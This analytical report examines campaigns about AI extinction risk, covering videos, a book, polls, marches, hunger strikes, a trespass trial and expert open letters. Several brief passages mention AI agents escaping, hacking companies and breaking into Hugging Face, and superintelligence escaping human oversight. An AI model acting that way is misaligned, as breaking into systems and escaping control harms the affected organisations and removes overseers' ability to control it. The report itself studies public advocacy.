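By comparison, $8 million of advertising at eight minutes per dollar would buy 64 million minutes of viewing, fewer than this one film received. But the film was an exceptional success. Its makers had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, which at the same total cost would have been at least $3 per view.

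80,000 Hours has no good data on what viewers of the *AI 2027* film did afterwards. Another 2025 video, by the small channel Siliconversations, was almost entirely an appeal to email representatives through ControlAI's website. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or about one email for every 40 views. At that rate, the *AI 2027* film would have led to 222,500 emails at a cost of 72 cents each. At one email per 1,000 views, it would have led to 8,900 at $18 each, and at one per 10,000, each email would have cost $180.

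The lower rates are more realistic for a film that tells a story and leaves its links to the end. The number of emails also overstates the number of people who wrote. ControlAI reports that more than 30,000 people sent more than 160,000 messages to US and UK lawmakers, roughly five each. Some of those people would have written anyway. A campaign that wants letters should therefore give every video its own link and compare videos by cost per new letter-writer rather than cost per minute watched.

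### The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for a general readership. A book is funded differently from a video, because a commercial publisher prints and distributes it and readers pay for their copies. It also holds attention for longer. Six hours of reading is about forty times as long as the average view of the *AI 2027* film.

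The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* bestseller list for combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth on the hardcover list. These lists rank books by weekly sales without giving the number of copies sold, so they do not show how many people bought or finished the book. According to the publisher's description, *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* named it among the best books of 2025.

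Reviewers disagreed about the book. Tim Urban, who writes the popular blog Wait But Why, said it might prove to be the most important book of our time, and the publisher quotes him in its marketing. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, takes the danger of AI seriously but complained that the book never properly defends a central assumption, that AI will become too powerful to stop before anyone can learn from earlier failures. The science writer Adam Becker rejected the book's premise in *The Atlantic* and argued that such warnings help AI companies by exaggerating what their technology can do.

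The book's effect on lawmakers is much harder to establish than its sales. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, testified in a series of Canadian parliamentary hearings on AI, but ControlAI attributes those hearings to its own work. Good evidence of the book's influence would be a lawmaker citing it in a debate or saying that it led them to support a particular measure. Sales and prizes alone are evidence only of attention, which is the first stage of influence.

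### How the question changes the answer

Pollsters have asked about extinction in very different ways. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a national survey released on 30 September. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes a survey of 2,064 American adults that Public First conducted for Politico in mid-September, shortly after current and former Anthropic employees had publicly warned about the danger. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) covers a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, cites a survey that the research group Rethink Priorities carried out in 2023.

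| Subject of the question | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Size of the risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate, including 37% who said significant or almost certain | The Blaze |
| Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely | The Argument |
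| Likelihood that AI causes extinction within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely | Wilson |
| Which of five threats is most likely to cause extinction | 4% AI, 42% nuclear war | Wilson |

Wording probably explains much of the range, though the dates and samples also differ. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can reasonably be very concerned, because the outcome would be so bad, and still say that it is unlikely. The phrase "could potentially" makes it even easier to agree. People have to choose one answer to the question about five threats, so someone who fears both nuclear war and AI is counted under only one of them.

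Naming AI may itself raise concern. In 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. When it later asked about "a technology" instead, the figure was 41%. AI is a technology, so the second figure should have been at least as high if people had thought of every example.

Liberals and conservatives have also moved apart since 2023. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. That gap is a concern for campaigners who want support from both parties. The Politico poll found less division at the extreme, with 17% on each side thinking AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

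Support for AI regulation is broader than belief in extinction risk. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% would not. More people were worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%). Many supporters of these standards may therefore have misuse in mind.

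Support for stopping AI development in polls depends heavily on the options offered. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down, which 47% chose. Only 30% chose to stop the development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. The question treated caution and speed as alternatives, and the result does not show that eight in ten voters would accept falling behind. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want AI to slow down and also want the United States to develop it faster than China. Both are possible only if China slows down too, so a campaign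 for an international agreement could build on these views.

### Agreement and votes

Few Americans who expect AI to cause extinction treat it as a leading political issue. In the poll by The Argument, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that highly. This means that only about one in fourteen of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, hardly more than the share among other voters.

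Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) gives a higher figure because it let people call any number of issues very important. Before the November midterm elections, 44% of registered voters called AI very important, which ranked it eleventh out of 16 issues. The economy ranked first, at 84%. AI was very important to 54% of Democratic voters and 34% of Republican voters. Vanguard's *US midterms* (2026) reports that a September poll by Emerson placed AI regulation among the most important factors in voting decisions, alongside the Iran war and jobs. A campaign can therefore find polls that make AI look like either a major or a minor election issue.

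Politicians may already have more to fear from voters over data centres than over AI in general. Pew Research Center found that 61% of voters dislike leaders who support building data centres nearby, and only 8% like such leaders. This reaction to a politician's behaviour is closer to a vote than general concern about AI is.

An issue that the public treats as a low priority can become important quickly. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. Awareness work may also have a delayed effect, by giving people an explanation and a demand before an event draws attention to the issue. However, repeated headlines do not always change opinion. In September 2026, 53% of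 Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, despite a summer of news about escaped AI agents.

### Could awareness speed up a race?

Some people who accept the extinction argument worry that a government official who hears that superintelligence could overpower every army on Earth might decide to build it before a rival does. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might develop an atomic bomb, and the letter helped to start the American programme. Yudkowsky's warnings about AI apparently persuaded some readers that the technology was important without deterring them from building it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

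The objection has some support in American politics. According to The Blaze, President Trump rejected Sanders's proposed ban on the grounds that the United States should lead the AI race. The CBS poll also found that most Americans want to stay ahead of China.

Campaigners can reply that governments already know AI may become very powerful, because AI companies tell them so when asking for electricity, chips and contracts. If campaigners stayed silent, officials would be left with the companies' version. This reply is much stronger now than it would have been in 2015, but it is weaker for governments that have not yet paid much attention to AI.

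A second reply is that the danger removes the reason to race, because if nobody can control superintelligence, whoever builds it first dies along with everyone else. This persuades only officials who think loss of control is likely. An official who puts the chance at 5%, and thinks a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction, could still conclude that racing is safer.

ControlAI argues that international limits are impossible without awareness of the threat, because countries will not pay for inspections and sanctions against something they do not understand. It wants enough governments to take superintelligence as seriously as nuclear war. Critics can also use this comparison. Wilson credits public pressure with contributing to the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests, but by then the United States and the Soviet Union had spent years building large arsenals. If the first uncontrolled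 superintelligence could be fatal, governments could not wait until after an arms race to negotiate.

The objection therefore applies most strongly to messages that focus on what superintelligence could do for its owner. Calling superintelligence a "national security threat" is ambiguous, since governments often respond to such threats by building the same weapon. An amendment to a British cybersecurity bill, which ControlAI says one of its supporters submitted, is more precise. It describes superintelligent systems as able to "escape human oversight", which makes the system itself the threat, even to the country that builds it.

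## Holding street protests and hunger strikes

Joining a march takes more effort than watching a video or answering a poll, and far fewer people do it. PauseAI organises lawful marches and rallies. In 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices, and San Francisco prosecutors charged members of Stop AI for blocking OpenAI's doors.

### Marches in London and San Francisco

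*Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that only two people came to PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. About 20 people protested outside the government's technology department in May 2024, according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). A protest in summer 2025 drew a few dozen people.

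The march of 28 February 2026 was much larger. PauseAI UK organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned mainly with present harms, and Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies. The marchers went from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* also reported a peak of about 300, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards.

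The main demand was that the heads of the leading AI companies publicly support a pause. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had already said he would in principle, and the marchers wanted the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to say the same. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reports that the coalition also asked the government to back binding citizens' assemblies on AI. *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) mentions coverage in *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Independent*, but no resulting promise from a company or minister. The turnout is a poor measure of support for a pause, because many marchers told Transformer they had come about data centres or the threat to creative work.

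In September 2026 tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days, after reports of AI agents hacking companies and a widely publicised warning of a 10% chance of human extinction by 2030. Few of them have marched. The group's demonstration on 21 November drew roughly 1,000 people according to ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026), or "hundreds" according to Yeni Şafak.

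Two weeks later Pull the Plug led a "March Against the Machines" from the BBC's headquarters towards Downing Street, calling for regulation shaped by the public rather than by technology companies. More than 30 organisations took part, including Amnesty International UK and Extinction Rebellion, according to LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026). News' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that opponents of data centres travelled from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff. This march also drew only hundreds, although Social Change Lab's message trial might suggest that these nearer harms would draw a much bigger crowd than extinction. People willing to spend a Saturday marching may respond to different messages from the average survey participant.

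*One year of PauseAI UK* estimates that attendance at the group's protests has doubled roughly every seven months. Starting from 300 in February, that rate gives about 720 by 21 November, so if 1,000 people really came that day, the group kept pace. The paper's most ambitious scenario is a march of a million people in Westminster. Reaching that from 1,000 would take ten more doublings, or nearly six years at the same rate, but the scenario relies on an AI catastrophe to bring people in faster.

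Turnout at San Francisco's AI protests has fluctuated. Stop the AI Race, a group led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, drew nearly 200 people in March 2026. Its march on 11 July drew about 400 according to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026), or just over 200 according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reports that only dozens marched on 17 September, when they also asked the city to declare an AI state of emergency. On 20 October a different group, Irreplaceable, held a walkout in 50 US cities and on college campuses, but KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported only about two dozen people outside OpenAI. Around 150 gathered there on 14 November to demand a treaty between the United States and China, according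 to Enikos' *Stop The AI Race*.

In March and July, Trazzi's group made a narrower demand, asking the head of every major AI company to commit to a pause if all the others did the same. This addresses the objection that a company stopping alone would fall behind. It is also easy to accept, because no company has to stop until every rival agrees. When an interviewer asked Hassabis about a collective pause in January, he answered "I think so", which did not oblige DeepMind to change anything.

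### The hunger strikes of September 2025

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. Trazzi and another activist, Denys Sheremet, soon began hunger strikes outside DeepMind in London. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop developing dangerous AI and use its resources to help end the global race. He gave a security guard a letter asking for a meeting with Dario Amodei, the company's head. Trazzi asked DeepMind to halt development if other companies did too.

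The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reports that Trazzi fainted and, on the advice of two doctors, stopped after about a week. Reichstadter continued for 30 days, until, by his account, his body was beginning to shut down. Amodei never replied, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026).

Hunger strikers try to make refusal embarrassing, so they have the best chance when the other side can give way without losing much. Anthropic could easily have arranged a meeting, though that might have encouraged more strikes. It was unlikely to abandon its main business because one man was fasting outside. The strikes did bring news coverage, and Trazzi used the attention to become an organiser of much larger protests.

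### Stop AI's blockades and the trial

Stop AI blocked OpenAI's entrances several times between October 2024 and February 2025. On Saturday 22 February, its members chained the front doors shut and sat in front of them. The offices were closed that day, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*, so the blockade can't have interrupted much work. Police said the protesters could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, and officers cited them and cut the chains, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS*.

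The defendants admitted what they had done and hoped to put the extinction argument before a jury. They planned to use the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. In California this defence requires an emergency and no adequate legal alternative, which is hard to show while other campaigners march and lobby lawfully. A member of the defence team made national headlines in November 2025 by serving OpenAI's Sam Altman with a subpoena on stage. The court threw out the subpoena in December.

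Wynd Kaufmyn, a 68-year-old former computer science teacher, became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to attend Stop AI's press conference on the trial's first day. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, testified as an expert witness, but in 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn of all four misdemeanours. The judge then dismissed one of them, interfering with a business, on free speech grounds. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports a sentence of 14 days in jail, of which Kaufmyn would serve seven, plus fines and an order to stay 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. By then Stop AI was turning its attention from the companies to City Hall.

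### Why opponents of data centres win more often

Local campaigns against data centres can point to projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 such projects in the US between January and March, worth about $130 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) covers the following three months and also mentions 142 protests in 42 states over one July weekend.

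Estimates of the planned cost of data center projects cancelled in the third quarter differ by a factor of two. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives $64 billion, while *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (Random Lengths News, 2026) gives about $130 billion, using data from the research service Heatmap Pro. These totals are rough because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned cost. Heatmap Pro's data also suggest that developers cancelled about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026.

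Protesters have more leverage over a data centre than over superintelligence, because a data centre usually needs permission from a council or planning board. That body can refuse and must decide by a set date. Its members answer to a small number of voters, so 200 angry residents at a hearing can threaten their seats, while a march of the same size in San Francisco doesn't threaten a president or a company's directors. Delay also helps residents, because the developer pays for land and finance while it waits. Companies building superintelligence can continue until a law forbids it, so they benefit from delay.

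Residents also don't need other towns to agree with them. If ten towns each had an independent, even chance of rejecting a data centre, on average five would succeed, and those five would get what they wanted. All ten would succeed only about once in a thousand times. A ban on superintelligence comes closer to requiring everyone's agreement, because one country or company that keeps developing it could be enough to cause the disaster. A government that agrees to stop must also trust its rivals to stop, while a town that rejects a data centre mainly loses tax revenue and some jobs.

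Local victories sometimes don't last. Hill County in Texas withdrew a one-year ban after a developer sued, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026). But opponents have made progress at the state level. Legislators in 14 states proposed moratoriums in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. Texas later paused around 1,800 projects while officials audit their effects. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes state and local governments imposing restrictions before developers have proposed a site.

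The Texas pause is an enacted rule for people who wanted a halt to construction, but it does much less for people worried about extinction. A shortage of new data centres could slow AI development. However, companies can still train more dangerous models in the ones they have, and the largest companies were expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026.

### What other movements' protests achieved

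Some of the best evidence that protest changes votes comes from comparing places where it rained on the day of a protest with similar places where it stayed dry. The comparison is useful because rain keeps people at home whatever their politics. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) used it in *Do Political Protests Matter?* to study the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. Where the weather was good, the local movement became stronger and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 elections. Each additional protester produced well over one additional Republican vote. Members of Congress from those districts also voted more conservatively.

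In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied protests led by Black Americans between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests moved about two percentage points towards the Democrats in presidential elections. In 1968, violent protests probably moved white voters 1.5 to 7.9 points towards the Republicans.

These results apply only loosely to AI. The Tea Party brought out hundreds of thousands of people in hundreds of places and had a party to vote for. AI marches have drawn at most about a thousand people in a few large cities, and neither main American party offers voters a pause. Civil rights protesters were challenging an injustice that television viewers could see. The Tea Party's local organising is easier to copy, because people who meet at a rally can go on to work together. PauseAI UK hopes eventually to have 20 volunteers in every constituency who write to their MP and ask for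 meetings.

A disruptive group can change how people see the moderates in its movement, which researchers call the radical flank effect. It can make the moderates look reasonable by comparison or make the whole movement look extreme. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments in which 2,772 people read about animal rights or climate groups. Radical tactics such as destroying property made the moderates look more reasonable and increased support for them, but radical aims did not.

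Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect outside the laboratory. After the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for a week, people who had become more aware of the group also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The disruptive group itself may lose support, however. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that extreme tactics reduced support for the movements that used them.

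On this evidence, Stop AI's blockades could help PauseAI, but only if people can tell the two groups apart. Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for decades, whereas PauseAI and Stop AI are young groups with similar names, and Stop AI's founders came from PauseAI. Support for a moderate group also doesn't amount to support for its policy. Wasow's results are a reason not to extend the argument to violence, regardless of what people say in an online experiment.

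### Violence and how organisers try to prevent it

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after threats that authorities attributed to Sam Kirchner, Stop AI's other co-founder. Stop AI said Kirchner had assaulted another member. On 10 April 2026 an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, with attempted murder.

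Moreno-Gama had no role in either protest group but had used both groups' public forums. He asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after hearing that it would. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, and reporters began asking her about the suspect instead.

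Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of both groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups and warns that ignoring peaceful critics breeds resentment. PauseAI argues in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that organised groups give frightened people an alternative to acting alone. Both effects are plausible, and one attack isn't enough evidence to tell which is larger. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, did not blame the AI safety community but told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was time to think about how to stop people developing extremist ideas.

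PauseAI's main precaution is to stay within the law. In 2024 its leaders ruled out even sit-ins for the time being, and one said they wanted to be the "moderate base" for other groups. PauseAI US vets volunteers and tightly controls its messages. Moderators of PauseAI's Discord server had warned Moreno-Gama about one ambiguous post of the 34 he wrote there over about two years. After the attack, a moderator banned him and began deleting his posts, which was standard practice, until colleagues realised that investigators might need them. Other organisers could save a suspect's messages before banning the account.

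Tone is harder to control at a public march. PauseAI UK deliberately uses measured language, but at the San Francisco march in July, three months after the attack on Altman's home, Trazzi led the crowd in chanting expletives at Altman and Amodei. Expelling someone doesn't always visibly distance a group from them either. Stop AI says it removed Reichstadter in 2025, yet he spoke at its press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, and Gazetteer SF described him as perhaps the best-known activist affiliated with the group.

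## Writing and organising open letters by experts and insiders

An open letter can get officials to read it with only a few respected signatories, whereas a march depends on numbers. Four letters have been the most prominent in campaigning on AI extinction risk. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called for a six-month pause. The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* that May. The Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025, and employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026.

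### How signatures make a view safer to state

Experts often keep an unpopular worry to themselves because they don't know how many colleagues share it. If ten researchers would each speak out only alongside nine others, none of them will go first. An organiser can solve this by collecting their names in private and publishing them on the same day. The Center for AI Safety gave this as a reason for its statement, writing in the preamble that it can be "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. It wanted to create "common knowledge", meaning that people know others share their view and know that the others know this too.

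Officials can rarely judge a technical argument themselves, but they can see who accepts it and cite those names when a colleague calls the subject science fiction. Someone who occasionally speaks to policymakers made this point in a comment on *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post about the 2026 letter. The commenter wrote that policymakers know they don't know what is important, so credible public signals help them justify acting.

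A list of signatories does not show how common a view is. Mowshowitz's post includes a rough count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* with staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google's AI operation. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or never seen the text.

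A signature also doesn't prove that the signatory agrees with the letter. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter to ask why they had signed. They heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had seriously hoped for a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Some signed to get the attention of regulators or the public. Others, such as the neuroethicist Peter Reiner, thought the letter would give companies cover for being cautious.

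The sample is small and excludes everyone who refused to sign. Even so, a minister who assumes that everyone who signed a letter supports its stated policy may be badly wrong. Campaigners who want to report support accurately should ask prominent signatories which parts of the letter they endorse before quoting them to officials.

### How wording decided who could sign

| Letter | Length | Main request | Addressed to | Signatures |
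|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | About 600 words | "Pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | AI companies, then governments | 27,565 by 5 May 2023 |
| *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | 22 words | Make reducing the risk of extinction "a global priority" | Nobody in particular | Hundreds of experts and public figures |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | 30 words | "A prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions are met | Nobody in particular | More than 15,000 on the first day |
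| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | About 160 words | "Technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development | The US government | 1,134 at launch, 1,386 by 6 October |

The pause letter gave people the most to disagree with. The Future of Life Institute described AI labs as "locked in an out-of-control race" and asked whether machines should spread propaganda or take over fulfilling jobs before it raised the prospect of nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter never uses the word "extinction". The institute called on labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. It also requested many other measures, including new regulators, audits, watermarks and legal liability for harm.

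This range of worries gave many kinds of experts a reason to sign. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and a few DeepMind researchers signed. But the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, who would have had to condemn a race their own labs were in, did not.

Two months later, all three signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" describes the danger more bluntly than the pause letter did, but it contains no deadline, threshold or policy. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can sign it alongside someone who puts it at 90%, and a company can sign without changing its plans. Even so, Meta's leaders did not sign, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out.

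The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement was again a single sentence, but it restored a policy demand: "We call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". This is the strongest demand in the four texts, but the conditions for lifting the ban, scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in", make it easier to accept. The first suits people who would welcome safe superintelligence, and the second suits those who mainly object to companies deciding for everyone. Signatories can therefore interpret the sentence differently. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban.

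The sentence also gives no reason for the prohibition. The Institute put the reasons in a preamble, which lists worries from economic obsolescence to "even potential human extinction", so Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry could each sign for a different reason. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, had written to the heads of all the major American developers but did not expect them to sign, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, did sign, according to Particle News.

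*Pacing the Frontier* had to attract the people who were missing in 2025. Mowshowitz identifies three choices that helped. The letter is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. It uses "pace" instead of "pause" or "stop". And it refers to a "real risk" of AI developing beyond our ability to "understand or control" it, without saying what might happen next.

The sentence about "intense competitive pressure" also helped. It explains why companies don't slow down alone, so employees could sign without blaming their employer. The words "building on work already underway" helped by linking the request to existing monitoring of new models, which Mowshowitz reads as a pitch to the White House.

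The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Some signatories held nearly opposite views. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want "an indefinite ban on AI development", while a colleague, Vie McCoy, was "not in favor of stopping". Nate Soares of MIRI would have asked for an option to stop before automated research "accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz preferred that version but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures.

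Headlines can undo careful wording. The Decoder correctly explained that the employees had asked for the ability to brake, not for a pause, but CNN's headline was *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Organisers who depend on such a distinction need a one-line summary for journalists, because few readers will see the original letter.

### Checking names and picking the moment

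The pause letter had false signatures. The Future of Life Institute had shared it under embargo, but someone posted it on social media early, and people maliciously added others' names to the list. This gave critics an easy reason to doubt the other signatures. The Institute admitted the problem in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) and promised that all the names at the top of the list were now genuine.

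The Future of Life Institute now confirms email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review each signature before publishing it. The Center for AI Safety confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact. Checking also affects the totals. The Institute published a count of 27,565 for the pause letter on 5 May 2023, while Struckman and Kupiec put the figure above 50,000 at about the same time. The gap may be due to thousands of names still waiting for checks.

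Insiders may need to hide their names from their employers. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list saved on launch day, with 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Anonymity lets more people sign, but outsiders then have to trust the organisers' checks. Anonymous signatures also do less to reassure nervous colleagues, who can't see who has already signed.

In the same copy, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta made up 98% of the signatories, and Anthropic employees alone made up 47%. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI, Musk's AI company, was conspicuously missing. Its absence matters because the letter is about coordination, and one developer staying out could spoil an agreement between the others.

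Most of the recruiting for an insider letter happens before the letter is published. About 82% of those who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by 6 October were on the list at launch. The Institute also approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before it published the pause letter, and Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names in its first report. An organiser who launches with 50 names and hopes that famous people will sign later is probably launching too early.

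Organisers also benefit from news that makes their subject feel urgent. The pause letter is dated eight days after the release of GPT-4, and *Pacing the Frontier* came out a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Sam Altman says in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI helped shape that letter's language. Getting several companies to accept a text usually takes longer than a week, so organisers who want to use such news should largely settle the wording beforehand.

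Opponents can use open letters too. Earlier that July, other technology companies signed a letter defending open models, which outsiders can download and adapt. Anthropic did not sign it, according to Willison (2026). Officials in Washington received two industry letters with different priorities within weeks of each other.

### What happened after each letter

None of the major AI companies paused after the March 2023 letter, and Musk was quietly founding a rival AI company at the time, according to Castanet. Reiner told Struckman and Kupiec that companies had probably slowed down a little, but admitted that it was impossible to know. Tegmark described the aim more modestly a few weeks after publication, saying that a key goal was to "mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation" (China Daily, 2023). The letter succeeded by that standard, but only at the attention stage.

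In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act also responded to the pause letter with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*. They rejected "some of its more alarmist statements" but agreed with its "core message" that powerful AI needed political attention. They promised rules within the Act for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and asked the European Commission and the US president to convene a summit.

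The Act the EU adopted in 2024 includes duties for developers of general-purpose models. A campaigner who wanted oversight can count that as an enacted rule, and the members are documented as having cited the letter before the Act was adopted. But they were already negotiating the Act, and they gave the rapid progress of AI, not the letter, as their main reason. The letter may have strengthened their case or sped up their work, but they did not endorse a pause.

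The Institute's other examples are weaker. It reported that UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, had used the letter to press governments on AI ethics. It also cited the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had asked US regulators that week to stop new GPT releases. The Center's head, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the pause letter, but this shows only that the two campaigns shared a supporter.

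The *Statement on AI Risk* was practical for politicians to quote because the whole text takes about ten seconds to read out. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out in full in her annual address to the European Parliament. She then proposed a global panel on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the one that advises governments on climate change (von der Leyen, 2023). The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) reports that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the statement in October 2023 while announcing an AI safety institute.

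Both leaders cited the statement publicly and gave the subject more than passing attention. Neither citation shows that the statement led to the proposal beside it, and the statement contained neither proposal. In Sunak (2023), *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, the prime minister called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology and described loss of control as an extreme and very unlikely case. Because the signatories asked only that the risk be made a priority, a leader can easily quote their statement without accepting their view of the danger.

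Only timing connects the statement to Britain's AI summit. Sunak's government announced the summit about a week after the statement came out, and the headline of City A.M.'s *Sunak in DC* put the two together. Sunak's spokesman cited the technology's rapid development to explain the summit. Members of the European Parliament had suggested a summit in April, before the statement existed. Campaigners would need a minister's diary, an internal memo or an interview with someone involved to show that the statement changed the decision.

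The October 2025 statement attracted far more signatures. The Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 on the first day, the Center for AI Safety soon reported more than 50,000, and the Institute's website later showed about 134,000. By then it was partly a mass petition, although it was still newsworthy mainly because of its famous signatories.

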